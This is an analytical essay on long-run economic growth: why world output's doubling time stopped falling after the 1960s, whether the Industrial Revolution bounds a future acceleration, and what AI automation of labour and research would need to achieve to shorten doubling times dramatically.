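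The two also disagree about how much the recent centuries should count. Christiano measures time in doublings of output, because he expects the growth rate to change after a certain amount of growth instead of a certain number of years. In De Long's figures that exclude new goods, output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and about seven times again by 2000. By that measure, the last 500 years provide as much evidence as the 11,500 before them. Garfinkel thinks the recent centuries can't help decide between the theories, because every theory was designed to explain them.

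Garfinkel's approach is right for explaining what caused the Industrial Revolution, but Christiano's makes more sense for forecasting, since it would be odd to ignore the best-recorded half of all growth. The choice also matters less for forecasts than readers might expect from their long argument, because Garfinkel agrees that if growth has already jumped twice, with farming and with industry, a simple extrapolation would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%.

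## Why did the doubling time stop falling in the twentieth century?

World output grew fastest in the 1960s, when it was doubling about every 14 years, and it has grown much more slowly in every decade since. The acceleration probably ended because people who grew richer began to have fewer children, so higher output stopped producing more inventors. But this change was too gradual to explain the sharp drop in growth in the 1970s and 1980s, which had more to do with the end of Western Europe's postwar boom and with crises in poorer countries.

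### Growth since 1960

The World Bank's estimates of output per person and population growth go back to the early 1960s. The next table adds the growth rates of output per person and population, in percent per year. The data come from *Constant GDP per capita for the World* and *Population Growth for World* in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Period | Population | Output per person | Total output | Doubling time |
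|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 1970 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 14 years |
| 1970 to 1980 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 19 |
| 1980 to 1990 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 23 |
| 1990 to 2000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 23 |
| 2000 to 2010 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 23 |
| 2010 to 2019 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 23 |
| 2019 to 2024 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 28 |

These figures use market exchange rates, which give poorer, fast-growing countries less weight than purchasing power parity does. At purchasing power parity, world output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. Growth was slightly faster than in the previous three decades but slower than in the 1950s and 1960s.

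The World Bank expects growth of 2.5% in 2026 and thinks the 2020s will be the weakest decade since the 1960s (Lichtenberg 2026, *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a ‘lost decade’*). The 1960s were the fastest decade in the table, so the 2020s would be the slowest of all seven.

Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1963, though some estimates put the peak in 1968. The rate varied by less than 0.1 percentage points between 1963 and 1971, then fell, dropping below 1% in 2020.

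Output growth fell by 2 percentage points between the 1960s and the 2010s. Slower population growth accounts for 0.8 points of that, and slower growth in output per person for the other 1.2. Growth in output per person fell until the 1980s and then partly recovered, while population growth kept falling. The doubling time stayed at 23 years for four decades only because these opposite trends happened to cancel out.

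### Why more output stopped meaning more people

In a Malthusian economy, higher output fed more people, and some of them had ideas that raised output again. The demographic transition, a country's change from high birth and death rates to low ones, broke this loop. Death rates usually fall first, so the population grows quickly for some decades until birth rates fall too. Worldwide, the average woman had more than 5 children in the 1960s and now has 2.3, according to Our World in Data.

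Jones included this change in his 1999 model of very long-run growth. People in the model divide their time between working and raising children. For a family that can barely feed itself, a higher wage makes food easier to afford, so the family has more children. Once food is a small part of the budget, the main effect of a higher wage is that each hour spent on children costs more in lost income. As wages grow, births therefore rise at first and then fall. The fall depends on the assumption that parents are fairly willing to have fewer children in exchange for other things.

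Richer countries could still buy more machines, but as Slate Star Codex's *1960* points out, "tractors can't invent things". Better schools and bigger research budgets could raise the number of inventors for a while, but neither comes automatically with higher output the way population growth once did.

Population growth could not have kept speeding up much longer in any case. To stay on von Foerster's curve, the population would have had to be growing 6% a year by 2010, which is more than births alone can achieve.

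Rising incomes may not be the main cause of the recent fall in births. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, find that births have fallen mainly outside the rich countries, and mostly among poorer, less educated women. They also think humanity is probably now below replacement fertility, the birth rate at which each generation just replaces itself. Whatever the cause, extra output no longer brings the extra people that the loop requires.

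The world population will keep growing for some time because so many people are young. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Population Education's *2024 UN World Population Prospects* (2025). Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

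The doubling time stopped falling partly because output no longer determines population, but that is not the whole explanation. In Kremer's simplest model, technology's growth rate is proportional to population, however population is determined. The world has about 2.7 times as many people as in 1960, so technology should be improving about 2.7 times as fast. Instead, output per person is growing more slowly than it did then, so something must have offset the effect of the extra people.

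In Jones's model, new ideas become harder to find. His full equation, written for continuous time, counts researchers instead of the whole population and adds the exponent λ:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is still technology, and φ still sets how far existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. L is the number of people doing research, and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of new ideas, because some of them duplicate one another's work. Dividing by A gives technology's growth rate:

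growth of A = δ · L^λ / A^(1−φ)

Jones assumes that φ is below 1, so the growth rate falls as technology improves unless L also rises. Growth is steady when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λ·n and the bottom at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives

long-run growth of A = λ·n / (1 − φ)

A larger research workforce therefore raises the level of technology, but technology can only grow steadily if that workforce keeps expanding.

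Suppose λ is 1 and φ is 0.5. Technology then grows at 1 × n / 0.5, or twice the growth rate of the research workforce. The next table assumes that researchers are a fixed share of the population and that output per person grows as fast as technology. (Jones's full model also subtracts something for crowding on a fixed amount of land.)

| Population growth | Long-run growth of technology | Long-run growth of output | Doubling time |
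|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 4% | 6% | 12 years |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 23 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 46 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | none |

Halving population growth eventually doubles the doubling time, but the effect is slow. If technology is growing by 2% a year when the number of researchers stops rising, it takes a hundred years for that rate to fall to 1%. Fewer births in 1970 also wouldn't have reduced the number of researchers until the 1990s. So slower population growth can explain why the acceleration ended, but hardly any of the fall in the growth of output per person between the 1960s and the 1980s.

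A shrinking population has a more drastic effect. If technology starts out growing by 2% a year and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, technology never exceeds four times its starting level. Jones explored this case in *The End of Economic Growth?*, where living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. Stanford's business school reports that he was surprised to find almost no middle ground between this outcome and endless growth.

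The number of researchers can also grow because a larger share of output goes to inventors. In Jones's 1999 simulation, people produce 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as in 25,000 BCE. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, and earlier ideas making new ones easier to find accounts for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from a rise in inventors' share of output, which Jones attributes to better property rights, including patents. However, he chose this share to make the model match the population record, so its rise includes whatever the rest of the model leaves unexplained. If the share did matter this much, growth had to stop accelerating eventually, because the share can't exceed 100%.

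### Is research getting less productive?

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues looked for direct evidence in 2020 by studying several technologies. They found that each needed more and more researchers to keep improving at its usual rate. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Alexey Guzey and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2021. Philippon explains in *Additive Growth* (2023) that they showed it is sensitive to how we measure productivity, and that many series don't seem to grow exponentially. Suppose technology rises from 100 to 200 in equal yearly steps while the number of researchers doubles. Percentage growth per researcher falls by three-quarters, but the yearly step per researcher falls by only half.

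The challenge therefore changes the estimated size of the decline more than its direction, as long as research effort has really grown. Whether it has is hard to check, because data on formal research spending cover only a fraction of innovation and rarely go back before the Second World War.

Falling research productivity is consistent with thousands of years of accelerating growth. Ideas may have been getting harder to find all along, with population growing fast enough to compensate until the 1960s.

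### Growth in equal steps

The economist Thomas Philippon finds that total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage as is usually assumed. If US productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was growth of 2.5% at first, but only 1.25% once productivity had doubled 40 years later. At that pace, the next doubling takes 80 years and the one after that 160, whereas under hyperbolic growth with a scale effect of 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

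Philippon fitted an exponential curve and a straight line to US data for 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict the years up to 2019. The exponential curve overshot, while the straight line stayed close to the data. In a broader test on postwar data, the typical error of a forecast 20 years ahead was 7% of average productivity for the straight line and 11% for the exponential. He then simulated 5,000 histories in which growth was exponential. In only about 2% of them, the straight line outperformed the exponential by as much as it had in the real ten-year forecasts.

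The straight line also gave better forecasts in all 23 countries for which Philippon had data since 1890. Even in Taiwan and Thailand, famous for rapid growth, productivity rose in roughly equal steps.

The size of the steps has changed only a few times. It increased in the United States around 1930, a change Philippon links to electricity. In British output per person since 1500, he finds earlier increases around 1650 and 1830. Bouscasse and colleagues also put the start of productivity growth in England near 1650.

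In Jones's equation, Philippon concludes that φ is 0, which follows only if research effort has stayed constant. If the number of researchers has risen while the steps have stayed the same size, φ must be negative, and the difficulty of finding ideas has grown even faster than Philippon's value implies.

Philippon's results are good evidence that productivity growth slows between breaks. They are much weaker evidence about the very long run, because a few straight lines, each steeper than the last, can approximate almost any curve that bends upwards. All the acceleration in his account happens at the breaks, which he doesn't predict. The breaks were 180 and 100 years apart, and the last was 96 years ago, but three breaks are far too few to establish a pattern.

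### Catching up and slowing down

World growth also combines growth in the leading economies with much faster growth in countries that can copy them. The next table shows annual percentage growth in output per person separately for the two groups, based on Maddison's estimates in the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*.

| Region | 1913 to 1950 | 1950 to 1980 | 1980 to 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
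| United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Western Europe | 0.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Asia | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| World | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

After 1950, growth rose by 1.6 percentage points worldwide but by only 0.6 in the group led by the United States. Most of the mid-century acceleration therefore came from countries that were catching up or recovering from war. So the last and steepest stretch of the hyperbolic trend depended heavily on a source of growth that runs out as countries catch up and recover.

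In Western Europe, it had largely run out by 1980. Output per person then shrank in Eastern Europe, Latin America and Africa between 1980 and 1992, so world growth slowed even though Asia kept growing as fast as before.

Since then, growth in Asia has kept the world's doubling time from lengthening much. In 2025, advanced economies grew by 2.0%, and emerging and developing ones by 4.5%, including 5% in China and 7.7% in India, according to IMF figures reported by ABC News. If every country had grown by 2.0%, world output would double every 35 years instead of every 20. Some of the gap in growth rates comes from faster population growth in poorer countries, but that is slowing too.

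Catch-up growth has already begun to slow. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) estimates potential growth, the fastest rate an economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. In emerging and developing economies, it falls from 5.9% a year in the 2000s to 4.1% in the 2020s. Worldwide, it falls from 3.6% to about 2.2%, a rate at which the economy would double in 32 years. Slower productivity growth accounts for more than 40% of the global slowdown, and weaker investment and slower labour force growth account for the rest.

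### Is this only a pause?

Half a century without acceleration is short on a scale of ten thousand years. Roodman thinks it is hard to rule out that the steady growth of the leading economies is a deviation from the longer trend that will last a century or so. He points out that the standard growth model assumes steady growth instead of explaining it. The most natural explanation is population growth, as Jones has proposed, but US population growth has fallen fourfold since the 1820s while growth in output per person has hardly changed.

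Jones can answer that the number of researchers matters more than the number of people, and that a rising share of people have gone into research. But if so, US growth has stayed near 2% for 150 years only because that rising share happened to offset slower population growth. This is possible, but it does little to explain why growth stayed steady.

The lack of a good theory is weak evidence that growth will speed up again. World output has risen about fivefold since 1970, or 2.4 doublings. With Roodman's scale effect of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen by a factor of 2^(0.55 × 2.4), or about 2.5, but it fell. Bad luck could explain part of a gap that large, but the fall in births is a better explanation, and births are still falling.

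Roodman also allows that growth may instead be moving to a permanently slower path. Falling birth rates, the increasing difficulty of research and the end of catch-up growth are all evidence for this. For growth to accelerate again, higher output would again have to lead to more researchers, but by some route other than births, such as machines that can do research.

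## Does the Industrial Revolution limit how large the next acceleration could be?

The Industrial Revolution doesn't set a maximum for the next acceleration. It shows that growth can speed up a great deal and stay fast, but it is a poor guide to how large another acceleration would be. Depending on how we scale up the British figures, output per person in the leading economies would double every 25 years or every 2.4 years after the next acceleration. Hanson's figures for the world give a doubling time of a few weeks.

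According to AI Impacts, people sometimes compare the possible consequences of AI with "the impact of the industrial revolution", apparently because they think the most ambitious technologies could plausibly have effects on that scale.

### A precedent, a typical size or a maximum

People who cite the Industrial Revolution may mean that large accelerations in growth are possible, that they are usually about as large as that one, or that they can't be larger. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

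The speedup after 1500 shows that growth can accelerate greatly, since no plausible error in the early figures could account for it. The steady growth of the past 150 years doesn't rule out another large change, because a forecaster in 1700 could have pointed to a much longer record of slow growth. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy similarly concludes that economic considerations give no good reason to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI this century.

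In Britain, growth in output per person rose from almost nothing to about 1% a year during the Industrial Revolution. No frontier economy has gone from 2% growth to 30%. Electricity and consumer goods transformed daily life in the decades after 1870, but the economist Tyler Cowen writes in Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) that he knows of no "extreme gdp or productivity stats" from that period.

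To estimate the typical size of an acceleration, we would need several cases and some reason to think they are similar on some measure, such as the ratio of the new growth rate to the old one. The Industrial Revolution is the only well-recorded case. The only other candidate in human history is the start of farming, which we know about from a handful of guesses about population.

An upper limit on the next acceleration is even harder to establish, because the largest acceleration so far need not be the largest possible. If the next acceleration is a random draw from the same distribution as the Industrial Revolution, it has an even chance of being larger. If the shift to farming also came from that distribution, the next acceleration has a one-in-three chance of being the largest of the three.

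### The scaling rules compared

The next table applies several rules to today's economy. The British rules start from 2% a year, the usual growth of output per person in the United States. The others start from 3.5%, the growth of total world output in 2025.

| Rule | Starting growth | New growth | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy's rule, based on yearly variation | 2% | 2.8% | 25 years |
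| Add Britain's rise of 0.95 points | 2% | 3.0% | 23 years |
| Multiply by Britain's ratio of about 15 | 2% | 29% | 2.4 years |
| Raise growth 1.46-fold per doubling of output (Roodman) | 3.5% | 5.1% after one doubling | 14 years |
| Multiply by 7, as for the world since the eighteenth century | 3.5% | 24% | 2.8 years |
| Multiply by 144, Hanson's ratio from farming to industry | 3.5% | 500% | 7 weeks |

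Hanson forecasts a doubling time of about two weeks because he starts from an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world has never reached. Roodman's rule describes a gradual rise instead of a jump. Starting from 3.5% a year, growth would pass 30% after output had doubled five or six times, which would take about 46 years. However, the growth rate has fallen since 1970, so the rule has predicted growth poorly for half a century.

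Some forecasts are lower than any of these. Cowen's best guess, in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), is that advanced AI will add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to annual US growth.

The rules in the table disagree mostly because some add to the growth rate and others multiply it. In Hanson's estimates, hunting economies doubled every 224,000 years and farming economies every 909, so the growth rate rose 246-fold, or by 0.076 percentage points. A forecaster in 1700 would have predicted a doubling time of 455 years by adding another 0.076 points, or 3.7 years by multiplying by 246 again. The actual doubling time in the second half of the twentieth century was 18 years, so adding overestimated it by a factor of 25 and multiplying underestimated it by a factor of 5.

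That is a weak reason to prefer multiplying, because it rests on a single test and the hunting figure comes from three rough guesses. Multiplying also has a serious problem.

### Fifteen times almost nothing

The British ratio is the growth rate of output per person from 1850 to 1913 (1.02% a year) divided by the rate from 1252 to 1652 (0.07% a year). A small change in the earlier rate changes the ratio a lot. Crafts and Mills put growth before 1663 at 0.03% a year, excluding the jump at the Black Death, and growth after 1822 at 1.03%. Their ratio is 34, which would raise 2% growth to 69% and double output per person every year. The margin of error for their early growth rate includes zero, so the ratio has no upper limit.

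Other dates give a much smaller ratio. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts growth in output per person at 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48% from 1700 to 1870. The same 3.7-fold rise would take today's growth rate from 2% to 7.4%.

The ratio for technology alone depends just as much on the dates chosen. In *The false calm before steam the index*, De Long guesses that the technology in use worldwide grew 0.056% a year from 800 to 1500, 0.17% from then until 1770, 0.33% from 1770 to 1870, and at least 2.1% since. Growth was therefore only about twice as fast in what he calls the Industrial Revolution era, from 1770 to 1870, as in the era before it, and it rose more than sixfold after 1870. The rate since 1870 is about 38 times the rate from 800 to 1500.

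Differences between growth rates depend much less on the early figure. Britain's growth in output per person rose by 0.95 percentage points on one set of estimates and by 1.00 on the other. So the rule based on differences is the one we can measure properly, although it did worse on the past.

### Clancy's alternative

Many people find growth of more than 20% a year hard to believe because it is so far outside experience. The usual reply is that people in the 1700s would have found modern growth just as hard to believe, and they would have been wrong. The economist Matt Clancy responds to this argument in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (2026). He wanted a comparison that doesn't depend on dividing by a number close to zero.

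Clancy thinks this reply is misleading. Single years with growth ten times the long-run average were fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began, but are much rarer now. A person in 1700 had therefore lived through many years in which output per person grew by 1% or more, even though the gains didn't last.

The contrast that Clancy finds is real, but most of it follows from the old average growth rate being so close to zero. Suppose that annual growth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 5 percentage points. If average growth is 0.07%, ten times the average is only 0.7%, and growth reaches that in 45% of years. If average growth is 2%, ten times the average is 20%, and growth reaches that about once in 6,300 years, although the economy is just as variable.

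Clancy then uses the standard deviation of yearly growth as the unit for measuring the acceleration itself. The calculation has this form:

rise in standard deviations = (1.02 − 0.07) / old standard deviation

new growth = today's growth + rise in standard deviations × today's standard deviation

For illustration, if the old standard deviation was 5 points and today's is 4, Britain's growth rose by 0.95 / 5, or 0.19 standard deviations. An equally large acceleration today would add 0.19 × 4, or about 0.8 points. Clancy finds that an acceleration like the Industrial Revolution would raise growth in frontier economies to about 2.8% a year, which is much faster than today but about a tenth of what the British ratio implies.

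### Is yearly variation the right unit?

Clancy's method sets the new growth rate at today's rate plus 0.95 × (today's standard deviation / the old one). This adds the British rise, scaled by how much more or less volatile the economy has become, so it would probably have failed in 1700 for the same reason that adding the unscaled rise did.

The adjustment implies that a steadier economy has less room to speed up, which is hard to justify. In a farming economy, much of the variation in yearly output comes from harvests. If medieval England had halved the variation in its yearly output by storing more grain and importing food in bad years, its later acceleration would count as twice as many standard deviations, and Clancy's method would predict a rise twice as large for us. If governments today found a way to prevent half of all recessions, the predicted rise would shrink, even though nothing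 about technology had changed.

The variation also changed along with growth. British recessions became smaller after about 1670, when output per person had just begun to rise, so growth may have improved partly because bad years did less damage. In that case, the variation used as the unit for measuring the acceleration was shrinking during the acceleration.

A more basic difficulty is that harvests mostly affect growth in single years, whereas the Industrial Revolution changed it for generations. One year of 1% growth in output per person would not have surprised anyone in 1700. But from 1850 to 1913 growth averaged about 1% a year, which raised output per person by about 90%. At the old rate, it would have risen by 4.5% over those 63 years.

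To judge how unusual that was, we should compare it with how much growth used to vary over periods of 63 years. This depends on whether shocks last. Take a yearly standard deviation of 5 points again:

If every shock is permanent: 5 / √63 = 0.63 points

If every shock reverses the next year, as with a bad harvest: 5 / 63 = 0.08 points

The British rise of 0.95 points is then 1.5 or 12 standard deviations, instead of 0.19. Someone in 1700 looking at long averages would have found it anywhere from moderately surprising to absurd.

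The forecast can also more than double depending on whether recessions and other shocks are assumed to have permanent effects. If the standard deviation of yearly growth today is 2.5 percentage points, Clancy's formula gives a new growth rate of about 2.5%. If old shocks reversed but modern ones are permanent, the same formula applied to 63-year averages gives 5.8%. That higher figure is likely too high, because US output per person has tended to return to its 2% growth trend, even after the Great Depression, so modern shocks probably reverse to a large extent.

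Clancy makes a good case against the fifteenfold analogy. Growth of 20% a year would be stranger to us than growth of 1% was to people in 1700, and the claim that it could happen needs more evidence than the fact that 1% would have surprised them too. The 2.8% figure is less useful as a forecast or a limit.

### A century or two

People who multiply today's growth rate by fifteen usually leave out how long Britain's rise took. By Clancy's dates, growth in British output per person began to accelerate after 1652 and settled at its new rate by 1850. Over those 198 years, the growth rate doubled almost four times, or about once every 51 years. At that pace, 2% growth in the most advanced economies would reach 4% in the 2070s and 29% in the 2220s.

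Total output sped up somewhat faster. Britain's annual growth rate rose 3.5-fold in a little over a century. The biggest step came around 1780, when growth rose from 0.85% to 1.48% a year. The same proportional increase today would raise growth from 2% to 3.5%. World growth took about 250 years to rise from its eighteenth-century rate to that of the 1950s and 1960s.

Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, describes a more sudden change, in which efficiency growth in England rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, "seemingly within 50 years of 1800". Bouscasse and colleagues, who use much of Clark's data, find that productivity began to grow around 1600. Even if Clark is right about the speed, fifty years is a long time by the standards of current AI forecasts.

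The benefits spread even more slowly. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, focus on how quickly growth could accelerate. They expect AI's abilities to keep exploding, but think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. Even that baseline is faster than the British pace during the Industrial Revolution. They take no position on 2080 or 2100, so their forecast is compatible with a very large acceleration that arrives slowly.

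Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* defines "transformative AI" as technology that changes the economy at least as much as industrialisation did, and far more quickly. On this definition, the Industrial Revolution is a precedent for the size of the change but not for its speed. The lab tracks twelve indicators and, as of July 2026, saw no decisive evidence of such a change.

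### Years or doublings?

Paul Christiano would object to counting in years, because he measures time in doublings of output. He thinks acceleration tends to arrive within a few doublings, however long those take. The Industrial Revolution was quick by this measure. British output doubled fewer than three times between 1700 and 1856, while its growth rate rose 3.5-fold. World output doubled about four times between 1700 and 1950, and after 1950 it grew seven times as fast as in the eighteenth century.

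If world growth rose smoothly from 3.5% a year to seven times that rate over the next four doublings of the economy, the change would take about 35 years instead of 250.

Whether to measure delays in doublings or in years depends on what causes them. If the main delay is the time the economy takes to grow enough to afford more research and equipment, then doublings make sense. But children take about twenty years to grow up whatever the growth rate, and old factories stay in use until their owners find them worth replacing, so delays of this kind are better measured in years. Christiano's measure, which uses doublings, has also been wrong since 1970, because it predicted that growth would speed up and it didn't.

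He has proposed calling an acceleration gradual if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first completes one in a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling would come without an earlier four-year doubling as a warning.

Hyperbolic growth passes this test easily. With Roodman's scale effect of 0.55, the four-year doubling ends 8.6 years before the singularity and the one-year doubling starts 3.2 years before it, a gap of more than five years. With a scale effect of 1, the gap is two years. It disappears only if the scale effect is 2 or more, far above any estimate for total output.

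In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano also describes how total economic growth might jump. Suppose an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. By the time it makes up 10% of output, it adds about 5 percentage points to growth, and about 10 a year or two later. He thinks this is a plausible route to sudden acceleration, but unlikely to produce what he counts as a fast takeoff.

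The Industrial Revolution comes nowhere near the marker of a four-year doubling, which world output has never achieved. It modestly supports the idea that acceleration is visible in advance, because the doubling time fell through 123, 92, 45 and 36 years before reaching 18. However, people at the time had no output figures that would have shown them this.

### Where a maximum could come from

Nothing in an economy limits its growth to fifteen times an earlier rate. To establish a real maximum, we would need to identify a constraint, show that it still holds, and calculate the fastest growth it allows.

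Human reproduction is a good example. In Jones's model, steady growth of technology depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. With the values used earlier (λ of 1 and φ of 0.5), total output grows three times as fast as the number of researchers. De Long reckons that a well-fed population without modern birth control can grow by about 2.5% a year. If researchers are a fixed share of the population, then

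maximum growth of output = 3 × 2.5 = 7.5% a year

and output doubles every nine years. Growth of 30% would need 10% more researchers every year, which no human population could supply for long. If ideas are easier to build on, with φ at 0.75, the maximum rises to 12.5%. The figure is uncertain, but it is the right kind of figure, because it changes when the constraint changes.

A country can get around this for a while by moving more people into research, but once it runs out of suitable people, it is limited by how quickly it can train new ones. Someone born today won't start doing research for about 25 years, by which time an economy that doubles every nine years would have grown almost sevenfold.

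Rich economies have already gained most of what they can from loosening the limit that land once placed on growth, so another acceleration would need to loosen a different limit. *Explosive growth from substitution* proposes to study the Industrial Revolution by identifying its key mechanism and then asking how far the same mechanism is at work now. The parallel would be an economy that substitutes machines for labour as Britain substituted coal for land.

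If people are still the scarce input with the next technology, the old constraints hold and 30% growth is out of reach. If machines can take over the work, including research, births and training no longer limit growth. Something else still would, but we can't infer that limit from Britain's experience.

Conversable Economist makes the point with Kremer's O-ring theory, in which the part that is hardest to replace limits the speed of a whole process. Even if some parts of a car could handle 300 miles an hour, the car can go only as fast as its other parts allow. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so even if all of it became free, growth would soon depend on everything else. The theory doesn't give a number for the limit on growth either. To get one, we would need to know which parts of the economy are hardest to replace, and we can't learn that from the Industrial Revolution because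 those parts were different then.

### Which history to extrapolate

In *a note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky says he thinks his expectation of explosive growth would mostly survive if better data refuted the hyperbola. The main alternative he has seen is a series of distinct growth modes, and extending that series also leads to an enormous acceleration. He quotes Hanson's "slow" case, in which the next mode doubles output every two years. Twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode lasted, would make output a million times larger in forty years.

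Karnofsky also argues, without relying on the early data, that most growth models imply explosive growth if machines take over both research and production. He rejects the idea that such forecasts need extraordinary proof because they would break a pattern of constant growth, since growth has not been constant over the long run in either account.

This last argument is sound, but it shows only that further acceleration is possible. Karnofsky's fallback to growth modes is weaker than it looks, as he partly admits when he writes that there are no very strong reasons to expect a regular pattern. On Garfinkel's account of a one-off transition, there is no pattern to extend. If growth changed once because a particular barrier fell, we can infer that barriers can fall, but not how many are left. Karnofsky's case would then depend almost entirely on the models and on whether AI can do what they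 assume.

Halperin, writing in November 2026, argues that the answer depends on whether we start from the last 150 years of steady 2% growth at the frontier or from the whole of history, in which growth has been speeding up. Published forecasts differ by about as much as this choice would suggest. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) contrasts two of them. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add perhaps 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next few years, while the research group Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20% once certain conditions are met.

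The two records measure different things, however. The steady 2% is growth in output per person in one leading country, while the long acceleration is in total world output, so they can both be true. The long record shows what happened while more output led to more people and more ideas, a link that broke during the last 150 years. The recent record is therefore the better guide as long as research depends on people, but the longer one becomes relevant again if machines restore the link.

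The recent period of steady growth is also short when measured in doublings, since output per person has doubled only about four times in 150 years. If we know only how long this period has lasted, and assume that today is equally likely to fall at any point in its total length, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is 150 / (150 + t). That gives an 88% chance that it lasts another 20 years and a 75% chance that it lasts another 50. The rule is crude, and steady growth could just as well end in a slowdown as in an acceleration.

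Averaging the anchors would be a mistake. Someone who gives a 90% chance to 2% annual growth and a 10% chance to 29% has an average forecast of 4.7%, a rate they don't expect in either case. Over thirty years, 2% growth would make people 1.8 times as rich, and 29% growth would make them about 2,000 times as rich.

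## What would AI have to do to shorten the doubling time as much again?

AI would have to raise world growth from 3.5% a year to about 24% to repeat the sevenfold rise since the eighteenth century. Output would then double every three years instead of every 20. Growth is limited by the number of workers and researchers, so machines would have to do nearly all the work of both. The machines would also have to be cheap for what they produce, because full automation with machines no more productive than today's would hardly speed up growth. Growth of 4 to 6% a year would require much less.

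### Machines that build machines

Adding machines can't keep growth going for long while each one needs someone to run it. If capital earns 40% of income, an economy that doubled its machines but kept the same workforce would produce only about 32% more. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output, so output Y would be proportional to the capital stock K:

Y = b·K

Here b is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output, and a share d of the capital wears out each year, then

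growth = s·b − d

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use typical values for the United States. Investment is 20% of output, the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output (so b is 0.4), and 5% of it wears out each year:

0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.03, or 3% a year

T = 0.693 / 0.03 = 23 years

The world economy already grows about that fast. Full automation would keep this growth going without new workers or ideas. For growth to speed up, people would have to invest more, or machines would have to produce more for what they cost.

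| Share of output invested | Output per unit of capital | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 3% | 23 years |
| 40% | 0.4 | 11% | 6 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 11% | 6 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 27% | 2.6 |

Even 0.4 is a generous starting point, because workers help to produce that output. Capital itself earns about 0.16 per unit (40% of 0.4), and a robot that was barely worth buying would earn the same. An economy made up of such robots would shrink by about 2% a year if it invested 20% of its output, because its machines would wear out faster than it replaced them. So robots would have to be able to do every job, and do it much more cheaply than people.

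MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect they will. They imagine a $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock and replaces five people earning $50,000 each. After $25,000 for electricity, maintenance and wear, it earns $225,000 a year and pays for itself in under six months. This calculation applies to the first robots; each additional one would earn less once there were enough to push down the price of manual work.

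Their other example is a factory that can build a copy of itself in two years. If three-quarters of all such factories are building more factories, the total grows 1.75-fold every two years:

T = 2 × ln 2 / ln 1.75 = 2.5 years

The doubling time depends heavily on the assumption that three-quarters of the factories build other factories. If only 20% did, the doubling time would be 7.6 years, even if no factories wore out. The two-year construction time is also doubtful. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it on how long it takes to build a power station or a high-tech factory today, when the rest of the economy supplies the parts. Automated factories would take longer to build new ones if they also had to produce their own steel, chips and machine tools.

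Raw materials would not stop this growth immediately. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels covering less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much energy as people use now. If energy use doubled every 2.5 years, it would grow a hundredfold in about 17 years. They estimate that these panels would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the world's known and suspected deposits, so producers would have to mine much poorer ores or use less copper.

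### Machines that do research

Extra output once led to more people and so to more ideas, but that link broke when richer people began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because anyone with enough computers can run more copies of a program.

Jones's equation for ideas is dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ, where L is the number of researchers, λ allows for duplicated work and φ for how existing technology affects the search for more. Ord applies it to AI systems that improve their own efficiency. The amount of research they do is C·A, where C is computing power and A is now how much work they get out of each unit of it. Substituting this for L gives

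dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(λ+φ)

If computing power stays fixed, growth is hyperbolic when λ + φ is greater than 1. Doubling efficiency doubles the amount of AI research, and for growth to be hyperbolic, the extra research must more than offset duplicated work and harder problems.

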